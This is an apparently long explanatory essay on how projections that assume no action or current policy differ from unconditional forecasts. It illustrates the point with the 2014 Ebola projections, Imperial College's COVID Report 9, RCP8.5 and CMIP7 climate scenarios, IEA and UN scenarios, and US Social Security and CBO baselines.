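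Now suppose somebody imposes a response on all thousand dangers, regardless of how severe they look. Of the 500 severe ones, 150 end in catastrophe, and of the 500 mild ones, 10 do, for an overall risk of 16%. If somebody instead prevents every response, 400 of the severe ones and 50 of the mild ones end in catastrophe, a risk of 45%. The response therefore cuts the risk by 29 percentage points, although in the observed figures it appears to add 7.

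In symbols, with A = 0 for no response, the two risks without a response are

P(Y | A = 0) = 1/9 × 80% + 8/9 × 10% ≈ 18%

P(Y | do(A = 0)) = 1/2 × 80% + 1/2 × 10% = 45%

Both sums use the same 80% and 10%. They differ in how often the danger is severe. Only one in nine of the dangers that people left alone was severe, because they mostly left alone the ones that looked harmless. Preventing a response tells us nothing about the danger, so the chance that it is severe stays at one half. (*Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example of a betting market whose prices estimate P(Y | A) and not P(Y | do(A)), because of how the contracts define the bet, although every trader knows the causal effect.)

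The observed figures are accurate when the forecaster publishes them, but they make a poor conditional forecast. A minister who read "25% with a response, 18% without" as advice would forbid the response, and the risk without one would then be 45%. An alarming forecast could raise the figure to 45% as well, by making people respond to mild dangers 90% of the time too, so that the few dangers they still left alone were half severe and half mild. In both cases the dangers themselves are unchanged, and the figure rises because the forecast changes which ones people leave alone.

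Publishing the 45% and the 16% avoids this problem. As long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, those two figures hold whatever people do about them. Boeken and colleagues extend their theorem to forecasts that also condition on known facts, so a forecaster who can measure severity can instead give separate figures for severe dangers (80% and 30%) and mild ones (10% and 2%). Severity is then no longer a hidden cause, but this works only if the response and the outcome have no other common cause.

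Hidden causes can also make the calculation that produced the 25% in the original virus example wrong. There the forecaster weighted the risk under each response by the probability of that response. This is correct for observed risks, which here give 55% × 24.9% + 45% × 17.8%, or about 22%, matching the 217 catastrophes in the thousand. The imposed risks give 55% × 16% + 45% × 45%, or about 29%, which is too high because the calculation ignores people's tendency to respond where it matters most. The original calculation was safe only because nothing in that example linked the response to the severity of the virus. Someone who takes a risk "if nobody acts" from an expert on viruses and a chance of action from an expert on politics can easily overestimate the danger this way.

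### What "if nobody acts" asks

A question about the risk "if nobody acts" could mean at least three things, and in this example the answers are very different.

Someone who has been out of contact for a year might learn that nobody responded to a danger and want to know how likely a catastrophe was. The answer is P(Y | A = 0), or 18%, because inaction is a sign that the danger was mild. An insurer pricing a policy after governments have decided to do nothing should use the same figure if it knows nothing else about the danger.

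A government deciding whether to act needs to know the probability of Y if something prevented a response, P(Y | do(A = 0)), which is 45%. It can't treat its own inaction as evidence that the virus is less dangerous. If it already knows that the danger is severe, the probability is 80%.

After responding to a danger, people ask what would have happened if they hadn't. The fact that they responded suggests that the danger was severe. Of the 550 dangers that met with a response, 450 were severe and 100 mild. Without the response, 360 of the severe dangers and 10 of the mild ones would have ended in catastrophe, or 67% of the total. Usually people also know that no catastrophe followed, as in 413 of these cases. If a response never causes a catastrophe, the 137 dangers that did end in one would have done so anyway, so the response prevented a catastrophe in 370 − 137 = 233 of the 413 cases,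 or 56%. If responses sometimes do cause catastrophes, the share could be as high as 79%. Even a perfect experiment couldn't determine the exact share, because nobody can observe the same danger both with and without a response.

The risk was 18% in places that did nothing, but places that responded and stayed safe would have had at least a 56% chance of catastrophe without the response. Critics who judge the warning by the places that did nothing may conclude that it was exaggerated and that the response was a waste of effort. Judging the millennium bug by countries that did little about it has the same problem, if those countries did little because they had less to repair.

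Philosophers draw a related distinction between indicative and counterfactual conditionals. The indicative "If nobody responded, the danger was probably mild" is about what to conclude on learning that nobody responded. It is true in the example, because eight in nine of the dangers that people left alone were mild. The counterfactual "If nobody had responded, the danger would probably have been mild" is absurd when the danger was severe, because leaving a virus alone doesn't make it less dangerous. Grammar marks the distinction less clearly before the event. "If nobody responds, there will be a catastrophe" has the form of an indicative, but a speaker can use it to mean either that inaction would be a sign of a coming catastrophe or that inaction would cause one.

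A warning is normally about what inaction would cause. People offer "Without mitigation, this virus will cause a catastrophe" as a reason to mitigate, and it is a reason only if mitigation would lower the risk. Read as a claim about observed risks, it would give 18% for inaction and 25% for action, which would seem to favor inaction. The figure in a warning should therefore normally be P(Y | do(A = 0)). The forecaster can make this clear by saying, for example, "if governments did nothing, however dangerous the virus looked".

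The do-notation removes the response and keeps everything else as it was, but a government that ignored a plainly severe virus would probably be unusual in other ways. It might be at war or bankrupt, and its hospitals might be worse too. A forecaster who imagines such a country in detail will give a higher figure than one who takes an ordinary country and removes only the response, so it helps to specify that the hospitals are ordinary.

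## Projections that assume nobody acts

A forecast of what would happen "if governments did nothing" can use either of two baselines. One assumes no measures at all, which means removing even those already in force. The other assumes no additional measures, so existing ones continue at their present strength. With either baseline, the forecaster also has to decide whether to assume that people would take precautions on their own.

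Suppose that each person with the virus infects two others if there are no measures and nobody is careful. Existing checks on travellers lower that to 1.8, and private caution lowers either number by a quarter. A single case then leads to this many new cases in the tenth round of infection:

| | Nobody is careful | People are careful |
|---|---|---|
| No measures at all | 1,024 | 58 |
| Existing measures only | 357 | 20 |

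Someone could honestly describe any of these as the result of "no action", and the largest is about fifty times the smallest.

The bottom row is close to a current-policy baseline, which has official rules in climate reporting, but the two can differ. If parliament has already paid for a thousand hospital beds that will open next month, a current-policy baseline includes them, while a projection that freezes today's measures leaves them out.

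### Ebola in West Africa

In September 2014, an Ebola epidemic was growing quickly in Liberia and Sierra Leone. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected the number of cases by 20 January 2015 "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior", such as fewer unsafe burials. Their assumption belongs in the bottom left of the table. The projection assumed that Liberia's existing treatment units, which held about 10% of the country's patients, would keep running.

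Reported cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days. The team expected about 8,000 by 30 September and, if the trend continued, about 550,000 by 20 January. They knew that officials were missing many cases, so they compared the number of hospital beds in use implied by their model with experts' estimates and concluded that reported cases should be multiplied by 2.5. This correction raised the January projection to about 1.4 million, the figure that became famous.

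A projection like this is very sensitive to the doubling time. Over the 112 days from 30 September to 20 January, 8,000 cases grow to about 600,000 if they double every 18 days, but to about 390,000 if they double every 20. Meltzer and colleagues warned that it might be more appropriate to limit such projections to about three months, though their own ran nearly five months past the last data they used.

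The same paper contained much lower figures. In one scenario, the share of patients in treatment units or safely isolated elsewhere rose to 70% by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by 20 January. In another, the team varied the date when the share in treatment units began rising to 70%. New cases peaked at 1,335 a day if the rise began on 23 September and at 4,178 if it began a month later. If it began on 22 November, new cases reached 10,184 a day by 20 January, when the model run ended. The team wrote in the abstract that the higher projections, including the 1.4 million, would become "very unlikely" as governments carried out the measures they had just promised.

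CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compared the projections with the cases reported by 27 December:

| | Projected without additional action | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

(These projections leave out the factor of 2.5, as they should when the comparison is with reported cases. For the same reason, anyone who compares the January projection with reported cases should use the 550,000 and not the 1.4 million.)

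The Liberian projection was 28 times too high as a forecast. That doesn't show it was wrong about what would have happened without further action, because Liberia did act. How much of the difference came from the extra measures is hard to say. Weekly cases in Liberia peaked in mid-September, before the newly promised beds could have done much, so earlier efforts and precautions by frightened families probably explain a good part of the turnaround. *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic*, a later simulation, estimates that each patient infected more than two others until mid-October and well under one afterwards. That is hard to reconcile with weekly counts that had stopped rising a month earlier.

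Sierra Leone is harder to reconcile with the model. If additional measures help at all, a projection without them should be an upper limit, but reported cases exceeded it by 24%. Better counting could explain the excess. By January CDC thought that officials in Sierra Leone were missing fewer cases, and had lowered its factor for unreported cases from 2.5 to 2.0. The projection comes to 19,000 cases with the old factor, and the reported count comes to 18,800 with the new one. Even after this correction, the country had about as many cases as the model projected without additional action. Either the additional action achieved almost nothing there, or the projection was too low for the situation it described. The second explanation seems more consistent with what happened in Liberia.

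Other modellers let the response change. In *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, the rates of hospitalisation and secure burial could vary over time to allow for new measures and behaviour. By November, Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014) had reported in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* that different models gave different answers for Liberia.

When CDC updated its own baseline in January, it again assumed no further changes in interventions or behaviour, and projected about 8,400 reported cases in Liberia by 20 March. The assumption was worded almost as it had been in September, but the conditions it held constant now included everything that people had done in the autumn. A baseline without additional measures therefore needs to state the date after which it assumes nothing changes.

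Many readers saw the September figures without the condition attached to them. Sheridan (2014), in a news report, opened with the 1.4 million and called it a worst-case scenario. Live Science's *Ebola Epidemic* did include the condition, and quoted the CDC director, Tom Frieden, who said that a surge of effort "can break the back of the epidemic". But it also used the phrase "worst case", which was wrong because both ends of the range from 550,000 to 1.4 million assumed the same response. They differed because it was uncertain how many cases officials were missing. The outcome could have been worse if the response had deteriorated, for example if treatment units had closed. CDC's January update included an upper estimate for a deterioration of that kind.

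CDC itself became less careful in how it worded the condition. In its *Questions and Answers* from September, the condition was "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior". In its *Questions and Answers* (2015), published with the update, officials wrote that the earlier estimates had looked at what could happen "if nothing were done to slow the spread". Nobody had modelled that scenario, in which Liberia would have had no treatment units.

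### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020 the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team, led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, published *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. The team projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if there were no control measures and people did not spontaneously change their behaviour. This is the strictest kind of no-action baseline, and the team called the scenario unlikely.

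The projection of 510,000 deaths also left out the extra deaths that would follow if the epidemic overwhelmed hospitals, although the team expected demand for critical care to exceed capacity as early as the second week of April. The figure was probably too low for a country that carried on as normal, and too high for any country where people could see what was happening and stay at home.

The team compared the no-action scenario with two kinds of policy. Mitigation slows an epidemic without stopping it, and even the best version they found would have left peak demand for critical-care beds at eight times surge capacity. Suppression aims to bring the number of people each patient infects below one. In the team's suppression scenarios, the government imposed distancing when intensive-care cases passed a threshold and relaxed it when they fell. Assuming each patient would otherwise infect 2.6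 others, the team projected 550,000 deaths in Great Britain with no action and between 12,000 and 48,000 under the strictest package, depending on the threshold.

The British government announced a lockdown on 23 March. Two days later Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths in the United Kingdom were unlikely to exceed 20,000 and could be much lower. Some commentators, especially in the United States, reported that he had cut his estimate from 500,000 to 20,000, and took this as an admission that the original model was wrong. Ferguson answered that he had based the lower figure on the measures then in force. He still expected deaths on the scale of the original figure without them, and said that if anything the virus looked slightly more transmissible than it had before.

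He was right that this was not a retreat. The 20,000 is well within the range of 12,000 to 48,000 that his team had published nine days earlier, alongside the 550,000. The response had changed. The forecaster in the virus example would be doing the same by quoting 60% before governments respond and 10% afterwards. But the confusion was understandable, since many people had heard first the larger figure and then the smaller one without the condition attached to each.

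There is a fairer criticism to make. In giving the 20,000, Ferguson had moved from comparing policies to saying what he expected to happen, and a forecast of that kind can fail in the ordinary way. This one did. Deaths in British hospitals alone passed 20,000 on 25 April. So the figure that critics treated as the sensible correction turned out too low within a month, while the one they mocked never faced a direct test. (Researchers can test the model behind it in other ways, such as by running it with the measures that governments actually took.)

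The projection was conditional on nobody acting, and it probably helped prompt governments to act. According to the British government's page for the report, the modelling informed policy in the United Kingdom and other countries.

The projection of 510,000 deaths leaves out private caution, so it is also a poor baseline for measuring what the lockdown achieved. One of the suppression scenarios ends with 39,000 deaths, which is 471,000 fewer. Suppose, for illustration, that private caution without government orders would have reduced the 510,000 to 250,000. The orders would then have prevented 211,000 deaths. That is still an enormous number, but crediting the lockdown with all 471,000 would include 260,000 deaths that private caution would have prevented anyway.

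### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Projecting climate change without climate policy takes far more guesswork than projecting an epidemic without control measures, which is a fairly well-defined problem about a virus and a population. Emissions a century from now depend on the number of people, their incomes and the price of solar panels as well as on climate policy.

RCP8.5 is one of four pathways that scientists adopted in the early 2010s as common inputs for climate models. In it, greenhouse gases and other human influences add 8.5 watts of heating per square metre by 2100, compared with preindustrial times. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a world with no climate policy that would produce this much heating. Population reaches 12 billion, incomes grow slowly, and energy efficiency improves at only about half its historical rate. Coal use rises almost tenfold by 2100.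 Governments do limit air pollution, through existing and planned laws and through stricter controls as countries grow richer. The paper also presents three variants with limits on emissions, and finds it technically possible to reduce the heating to 2.6 watts per square metre even in this world.

The IPCC's 2013 report projected about 4.3°C of warming by the last two decades of the century under RCP8.5 (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, *Factcheck*). According to Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, other scenarios without climate policy had much lower emissions, some as low as RCP4.5, the second-lowest of the four pathways, and RCP8.5 stood at around the 90th percentile of the published no-policy scenarios. That ranking doesn't mean RCP8.5 had a 10% chance of coming true, because nobody designed the scenarios to be equally likely (*High radiative forcing climate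 scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*).

Many researchers called RCP8.5 "business as usual". By 2019, when Hausfather published *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, a sizeable share of recent studies of climate impacts relied on it, often under that name. The name implies both that the world is on a course without climate policy and that a high-end version of that course is typical.

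Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Hausfather considers criticism of the "business as usual" label reasonable, and adds that RCP8.5 was never meant to represent business as usual. That is a little too kind to the modellers, because Riahi and colleagues themselves called it "a relatively conservative business as usual case". They wrote "a" rather than "the" and were comparing it with many other scenarios, but climate scientists could still have taken the label from their paper.

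Hausfather and Peters (2020), in the Nature commentary *Emissions*, asked scientists to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. Schmidt (2020), responding in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but thought the point "just not very substantive". Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, connected the commentary with an earlier piece by Hausfather that a newspaper article had used to dismiss the need for rapid cuts in emissions. Other critics objected to giving scenarios best-estimate probabilities at all, because these could make decision-makers too certain.

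That last objection is serious, but it doesn't justify the label. A scientist who calls a scenario "business as usual" tells readers that it is likely, without giving a number that anyone could dispute. Better defences of RCP8.5 were that some risks appear only at high levels of warming, and that warming may release more carbon from soils and oceans than modellers had allowed for, so lower emissions could still produce much of the same heating. These are reasons to study a very hot world, but they don't make RCP8.5 the expected result of present policy.

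### What replaces RCP8.5

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out seven new scenarios for the next generation of climate models. They judged the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, to have "become implausible", because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends in emissions. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model once the final data came out in September:

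| Scenario | Climate policy | CO2 in 2100, billion tonnes a year | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | None | 126 | 4.7°C |
| High (new) | Governments roll back existing policies | 55 | 3.3°C |
| Medium (new) | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 34 | 2.9°C |

The new set has no scenario for a world that never had a climate policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that High is neither "business as usual" nor a no-policy reference for the other scenarios. They assign no probabilities and tell readers not to treat even Medium as the most likely outcome.

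"No measures at all" is ambiguous in another way, because it can mean that governments repeal their measures today or that they never adopted any. The difference is small for a new virus but large and growing for climate change, because decades of subsidies helped to make solar panels cheap, and people would still know how to build them if governments repealed the subsidies.

The new scenarios still deliberately leave out damage from climate change to harvests, economies and people, because researchers will use the results to estimate that damage and would otherwise count it twice. Van Vuuren and colleagues say they judge the scenarios plausible on the assumption that there are no such impacts. The omission matters most in High, where the damage would be greatest. Report 9 similarly left overwhelmed hospitals out of the scenario in which they were most likely.

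Dropping RCP8.5 doesn't rule out extreme warming. According to the World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer*, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, because scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate will respond to a given amount of emissions.

Donald Trump responded to the news in May 2026 by announcing that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues reply that the IPCC neither produces nor owns the scenarios, and that scenarios are not predictions. The first reply is correct. The second fairly describes what the modellers intended, but it isn't a complete defence. A projection's assumptions can be wrong, and critics had argued since 2017 that a return to coal as large as RCP8.5 assumed was exceptionally unlikely. The scientists who called RCP8.5 "business as usual" had also used it as a prediction.

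### Measuring the value of acting

A no-action figure is mainly useful for comparison with the figure expected under a policy. A minister who is told that 39,000 people would die under a policy can't judge whether it is worth adopting without knowing how many would die otherwise. The comparison can hold despite quite large errors if they change both figures by the same proportion. If Ferguson's team had assumed a death rate twice the true one, the correct figures would have been about 255,000 and 19,500, and the policy would still have prevented more than 90% of the deaths.

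When a no-policy baseline is compared with a current-policy projection, errors in the baseline alone do not cancel out. The old SSP5-8.5 scenario is roughly 1.7°C warmer in 2100 than a continuation of today's policies, but Hausfather and colleagues estimate that policy and technology have together lowered expected warming by only about 0.7°C, measured from the average of the published no-policy scenarios, about 3.5°C. The other degree of difference arises because SSP5-8.5 is an extreme baseline. They admit that nobody can know what the world would have been like without climate policy. *How different are RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 climate change impacts?* goes further, and dismisses as revisionist history the idea that climate policy is the main reason RCP8.5 became implausible. The 0.7°C estimate doesn't settle that dispute, because it combines the effects of policy and cheaper technology, which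 are hard to separate.

A no-action figure is a poor forecast mainly because people do act, and they are more likely to act when the danger looks worse. In the virus example, a 70% chance of a response gave an unconditional forecast of 25%. If frightening news from the first affected cities makes a response 95% likely, the unconditional forecast falls to 12.5%, although the virus is no less dangerous. The no-action figure is still 60%, which is now nearly five times the unconditional forecast.

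A projection that assumes nobody acts is more accurate over periods too short for anyone to change much. Meltzer and colleagues checked their Ebola model against cases reported about two weeks after their last data. It was 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone. By late December, the same method was too high for Liberia by a factor of 28.

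## Projections that assume current policy continues

Suppose the virus reaches a country where the law already requires travellers to take a test. The health minister has announced that schools will close next month, but nobody has drafted the order. The prime minister has promised a hospital bed for every patient without saying where the beds will come from. A current-policy baseline, which adds nothing to today's laws and policies, includes the tests and probably excludes the promised beds, but it could include or exclude the school closures. Two honest forecasters could therefore give different figures for "current policy" even if they agree about the virus, the country and what its politicians have said.

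### What governments report to the UN

The clearest official vocabulary for this comes from the UN climate convention. Its reporting guidelines sort policies by how far they have progressed. A government has "implemented" a policy if, for example, the law is in force or the money has been allocated. It has "adopted" a policy if it has formally decided on it and clearly committed itself to going ahead. A "planned" policy is still under discussion but has a realistic chance of adoption. Governments can then report up to three projections of their emissions:

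| Projection | Policies it includes |
|---|---|
| Without measures | None that the government implemented, adopted or planned after a chosen starting year |
| With measures | Implemented and adopted policies |
| With additional measures | Implemented, adopted and planned policies |

The projection without measures is a no-action baseline, and the policies it leaves out depend on its starting year. If a country introduced a carbon tax in 2015, the projection excludes the tax if it starts from 2010 and includes it if it starts from 2020.

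The "with measures" projection is the current-policy baseline. It covers the law in force as well as decisions that officials have yet to carry out. The minister's school closures would be included if the cabinet had formally decided on them, and would otherwise belong with the additional measures. The prime minister's promise of beds would not be included in any projection, because there is no policy behind it.

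The Paris Agreement requires member countries to report projections, but the rule quoted in a presentation by Moosmann only encourages this from developing countries that need flexibility because of their limited capacities. The only compulsory projection is the one "with measures", which describes where existing decisions lead. The rules also forbid using these projections to judge a country's progress towards its climate pledge, unless the country has named one of them as its baseline. This precaution is sensible because a government may still have ten years to make better decisions.

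### The energy agency's two scenarios

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* each autumn with several scenarios. The Current Policies Scenario includes laws and regulations already in place. The Stated Policies Scenario adds measures that governments have formally proposed or set out in official strategies, though the agency first assesses whether markets, infrastructure and finance will allow them. Neither assumes that countries will meet their climate pledges. The Announced Pledges Scenario assumes they will, in full and on time, but the agency left it out in 2025 because many countries were late with their new targets.

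A forecaster also has to decide what happens when a policy runs out. In IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), the Current Policies and Stated Policies scenarios both assume that Japanese fuel-efficiency standards will bring new cars down to about 4 litres per 100 km by 2030. After that, Current Policies keeps new cars at 4 litres, while Stated Policies has them improve to about 3 litres by 2050, on the assumption that Japan will keep tightening the standard as it has before. Neither scenario is a literal reading of the law, because if a standard expires in 2030 and nobody renews it, carmakers are free to sell less efficient cars in 2031.

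The two scenarios in the 2025 outlook diverge a good deal, according to IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* and, for the starting level of oil demand, Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025):

| | Current Policies | Stated Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Oil demand, million barrels a day | Rises from 100 in 2024 to 113 in 2050 | Levels off at 102 around 2030, then slowly declines |
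| Energy-related CO2 in 2050, tonnes a year | About 38 billion | Less than 30 billion |
| Warming in 2100 | Almost 3°C | 2.5°C |

The difference of almost half a degree reflects both the policies that governments have announced but not yet enacted and the agency's assumption of slower technological progress in Current Policies. In that scenario, the world adds about 540 gigawatts of solar power a year until 2035, roughly what it adds today, partly because grids can't absorb more. Some unknown part of the half-degree therefore comes from pessimistic assumptions about grids and finance rather than from whether governments enact their announced policies.

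For the same reason, the IEA warns against calling Current Policies "business as usual", the label that caused trouble when it was applied to RCP8.5. If a new technology is already spreading quickly, business as usual would mean that it keeps spreading quickly.

### Dropped in 2020, restored in 2025

The agency published the Current Policies Scenario for years and last included it in 2019. In 2020 the agency said it was "difficult to imagine" such a path prevailing in the circumstances, according to Evans and Nam (2025) in *IEA*, their article about the outlook for the climate news site Carbon Brief. The agency later said that it had stopped amid the turmoil of the pandemic, when policies were changing fast, and that the scenario was worth revisiting once the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed had passed.

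Evans and Nam give pressure from the United States as another reason. The US pays 14% of the agency's budget, and Trump administration officials had complained for months about projections in which demand for fossil fuels soon peaked. Energy secretary Chris Wright called the idea of a peak in oil demand "nonsensical", according to The Star's *IEA’s bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump* (2025). The agency's explanation shows why it could bring the scenario back, but hardly why it did so in 2025 rather than a year or two earlier. US pressure explains the timing better, though it doesn't make the scenario a bad one.

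NCEA, an American energy think tank, argued in *The return of realism in global oil forecasts* that all the 2024 projections assumed countries would achieve their energy-transition goals, and that none showed the path the world was actually on. The criticism was partly reasonable, because readers could not learn from the 2024 outlook where enacted laws alone would lead, though they now can. But Stated Policies never assumed that every goal would be met, and the path set by enacted laws alone is not necessarily the likely one.

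Evans and Nam describe the Current Policies scenario as a world in which governments abandon their plans. For example, Japan and South Korea fail to carry out their latest electricity plans, and India and Brazil never start their emissions trading schemes as intended. This would have to happen for the scenario to come true, but the agency can leave unfinished plans out of its calculation without expecting governments to drop them. ACCR (2025), a shareholder advocacy group, calls the agency's assumption implausible, which is a better objection to using the scenario as a forecast than to publishing it.

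ACCR also compared successive editions of Current Policies and found that the world's supply of fossil energy up to 2040 is 8% lower in the 2025 edition than in the 2019 edition, and 11% lower than in the 2015 edition. The IEA reports that emissions in 2050 are about 10 billion tonnes lower in the 2025 edition than in the 2019 edition. Anyone who used the older editions as forecasts has therefore had to revise them downwards, as one would expect if governments keep adding policies and technology keeps getting cheaper.

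Governments also remove policies, so emissions can exceed a current-policy baseline. After US policy changed, the 2025 World Energy Outlook projected 30% less renewable capacity in the United States in 2035 than the 2024 edition had, even in its Stated Policies Scenario. Projected warming in that scenario rose from 2.4°C to 2.5°C between the two editions.

The latest edition came out in November 2026, during a war with Iran that had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for about a fifth of the world's oil. The agency called this the largest energy shock in history. Even so, Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the main scenarios changed little, presumably in part because they follow policies, and governments take time to respond to a crisis with new ones. Oil demand in Stated Policies is just over 101 million barrels a day in 2035, according to The Jerusalem Post's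 *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. The agency added an Additional Response Case, in which governments react to the crisis by speeding up electrification and saving energy. In that case, oil demand is 97 million barrels a day in 2035 and 85 million in 2050.

Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026) gives warming of 2.5°C to 2.9°C across the current and stated policies scenarios, while Evans puts the lower end of the IEA's outlook at 2.4°C. Headwaters Wire also quotes the agency's director, Fatih Birol, as saying that none of the scenarios are forecasts. The agency says this every year, but people still argue each year about which scenario is realistic.

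### How much the pledges are worth

Each year the UN Environment Programme compares what governments are doing and promising with what their climate goals require. Its *Emissions Gap Report* of October 2026 projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). The 2.6°C figure assumes that governments keep their pledges, although the newspaper's headline makes it sound as though they are falling short of them. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) likewise says that global commitments put the world "on course" for 2.6°C. If "on course" means "as things are going", the relevant figure is 2.8°C.

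Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, separates the pledges further. Its figures, from Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), can be set beside those of the two agencies:

| What governments do | Who estimates it | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to laws in force | IEA, 2025 | 2.9°C |
| Continue current policies | UN Environment Programme, 2026 | 2.8°C |
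| Continue current policies | Climate Action Tracker, 2026 | 2.7°C |
| Carry out pledges | UN Environment Programme, 2026 | 2.6°C |
| Meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 | Climate Action Tracker, 2026 | 2.6°C |
| Carry out credible stated plans | IEA, 2025 | 2.5°C |
| Also meet binding long-term targets | Climate Action Tracker, 2026 | 2.1°C |
| Meet every target they have announced | Climate Action Tracker, 2026 | 1.9°C |

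Estimates of the warming that would result from what governments have already decided range from 1.9°C to 2.9°C, depending on what counts as a decision. Most of that spread comes from whether the estimate includes long-term targets, such as net-zero emissions by 2050. These are the easiest promises to make, because most of the politicians who make them will have retired before anyone can check whether the targets were met.

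Small differences between organisations' projections can come from which figure they report rather than from policy. The UN programme has usually quoted a temperature that the world has about a two-in-three chance of staying below, while Climate Action Tracker uses the middle of its range, which gives a lower number for the same emissions. For current policies alone, that range runs from 2.2°C to 3.4°C, mainly because of uncertainty about how the climate will respond.

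Some pledges are themselves conditional. Many developing countries have offered to cut emissions by one amount regardless and by a larger amount if they receive help from abroad, usually money. A projection that includes the conditional pledges therefore also assumes that donors will provide this help.

The goal against which projections are compared can also change. The 2026 report measures the emissions gap against a new scenario in which governments start to cut emissions sharply from 2025. The scenario in the previous report had them start in 2020, which they did not do. According to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces the report's text, the gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes if countries carry out their conditional pledges. Measured against the old scenario, it would have been 25 billion. The change is reasonable because 2020 has passed. The difference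 of 9 billion tonnes comes from the change of scenario, but a reader who saw only the two figures could think that governments had closed about a third of the gap. The new scenario requires a 45% cut from 2025 levels by 2035, and the new pledges would bring a cut of 11% to 15% if carried out in full.

A current-policy projection would have been a better forecast lately than the IEA's revisions suggest. Climate Action Tracker's estimate of warming under current policies was 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024 and is now 2.7°C. The project says that climate action has stalled for five years, with good and bad changes cancelling out. Governments have done a lot in that time, but the assumption in 2021 that they would add nothing on balance would have been about right so far.

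### Social Security after the money runs out

Public finance has older and stricter current-policy baselines, some of them set by statute. Social Security, the US state pension scheme, pays benefits from payroll taxes and from reserves held in two trust funds, one for retired workers and survivors and one for disabled workers. The scheme's trustees report each year on how long the reserves will last if the law doesn't change. In their 2025 report, they projected that the fund for retired workers and survivors would run out in 2033. Incoming taxes would then cover 77% of promised benefits, so someone due $2,000 a month would get $1,540. If that fund could also draw on the disability fund, the money would last until 2034, and 81% of promised benefits would then be payable.

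Those figures assume that Congress does nothing for eight years as a 23% pension cut approaches. Congress has never let such a cut take effect. In 1982 the trustees projected that the retirement fund would be unable to pay benefits on time from July 1983, and Congress passed a rescue that spring. In 2015 they projected that the disability fund would run out in late 2016, and Congress moved payroll tax revenue into it. Both times Congress changed the law that the trustees had assumed would continue, quite possibly because of their projections.

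Congress can also bring the date closer. A tax act passed in July 2025 reduced the income tax that flows to the trust funds. A month later, the scheme's chief actuary moved the retirement fund's date from early 2033 to late 2032, solely because the law assumed in the projection had changed.

The trustees' figure tells a legislator the size of the shortfall that Congress has to close. A fifty-year-old planning for retirement needs an unconditional forecast. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that Congress will prevent the cut and a 10% chance that it won't, she should expect on average 97.7% of her scheduled benefit, and might prepare for the bad case as well. Someone who reads the 77% as a prediction will save more than that person would, and someone who hears "Congress always fixes it" may save too little. (The present shortfall is also much larger than the one in 2015, so the precedents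 are only moderately reassuring.)

"Existing law" doesn't settle what happens to the pensions, because one part of it sets the benefits that people are due and another prevents the scheme from paying out money it doesn't have. The trustees' projections show benefits being cut once the fund is empty. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the non-partisan agency that projects the federal budget and estimates the cost of bills, has to follow a 1985 statute under which its baseline assumes full payment even then. So for the same year, the trustees project that retirees will receive 77% of their benefits and the CBO projects 100%, although both are working from existing law. Compared with the trustees' assumption, the CBO's makes both future pensions and future deficits look larger.

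### One tax bill, two costs

Apart from such exceptions, the CBO's baseline assumes that current law takes effect as written, including expiry dates. Those dates became very important in 2025, because most of the income tax cuts for individuals that Congress had passed in 2017 were due to end after that year. Republicans proposed a bill to make them permanent, cut other taxes and reduce some spending.

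Under current law, taxes would have gone up in 2026, so keeping them down had a cost. Senate Republicans measured the bill against current policy instead. On that baseline the 2017 tax rates simply continued, and extending them cost nothing. The CBO estimated the version that reached the Senate floor both ways, for the years 2025 to 2034:

| Baseline | Effect on deficits over ten years |
|---|---|
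| Current law: the 2017 cuts expire | Up by about $3.3 trillion |
| Current policy: the 2017 cuts continue | Down by about $0.5 trillion |

The bill, the taxes people would pay and the money the government would borrow are the same in both rows. Nearly all of the $3.8 trillion difference between the rows is the cost of continuing the 2017 tax cuts, which the second baseline already included. By the usual measure, the act the president signed in July added about $3.4 trillion to deficits.

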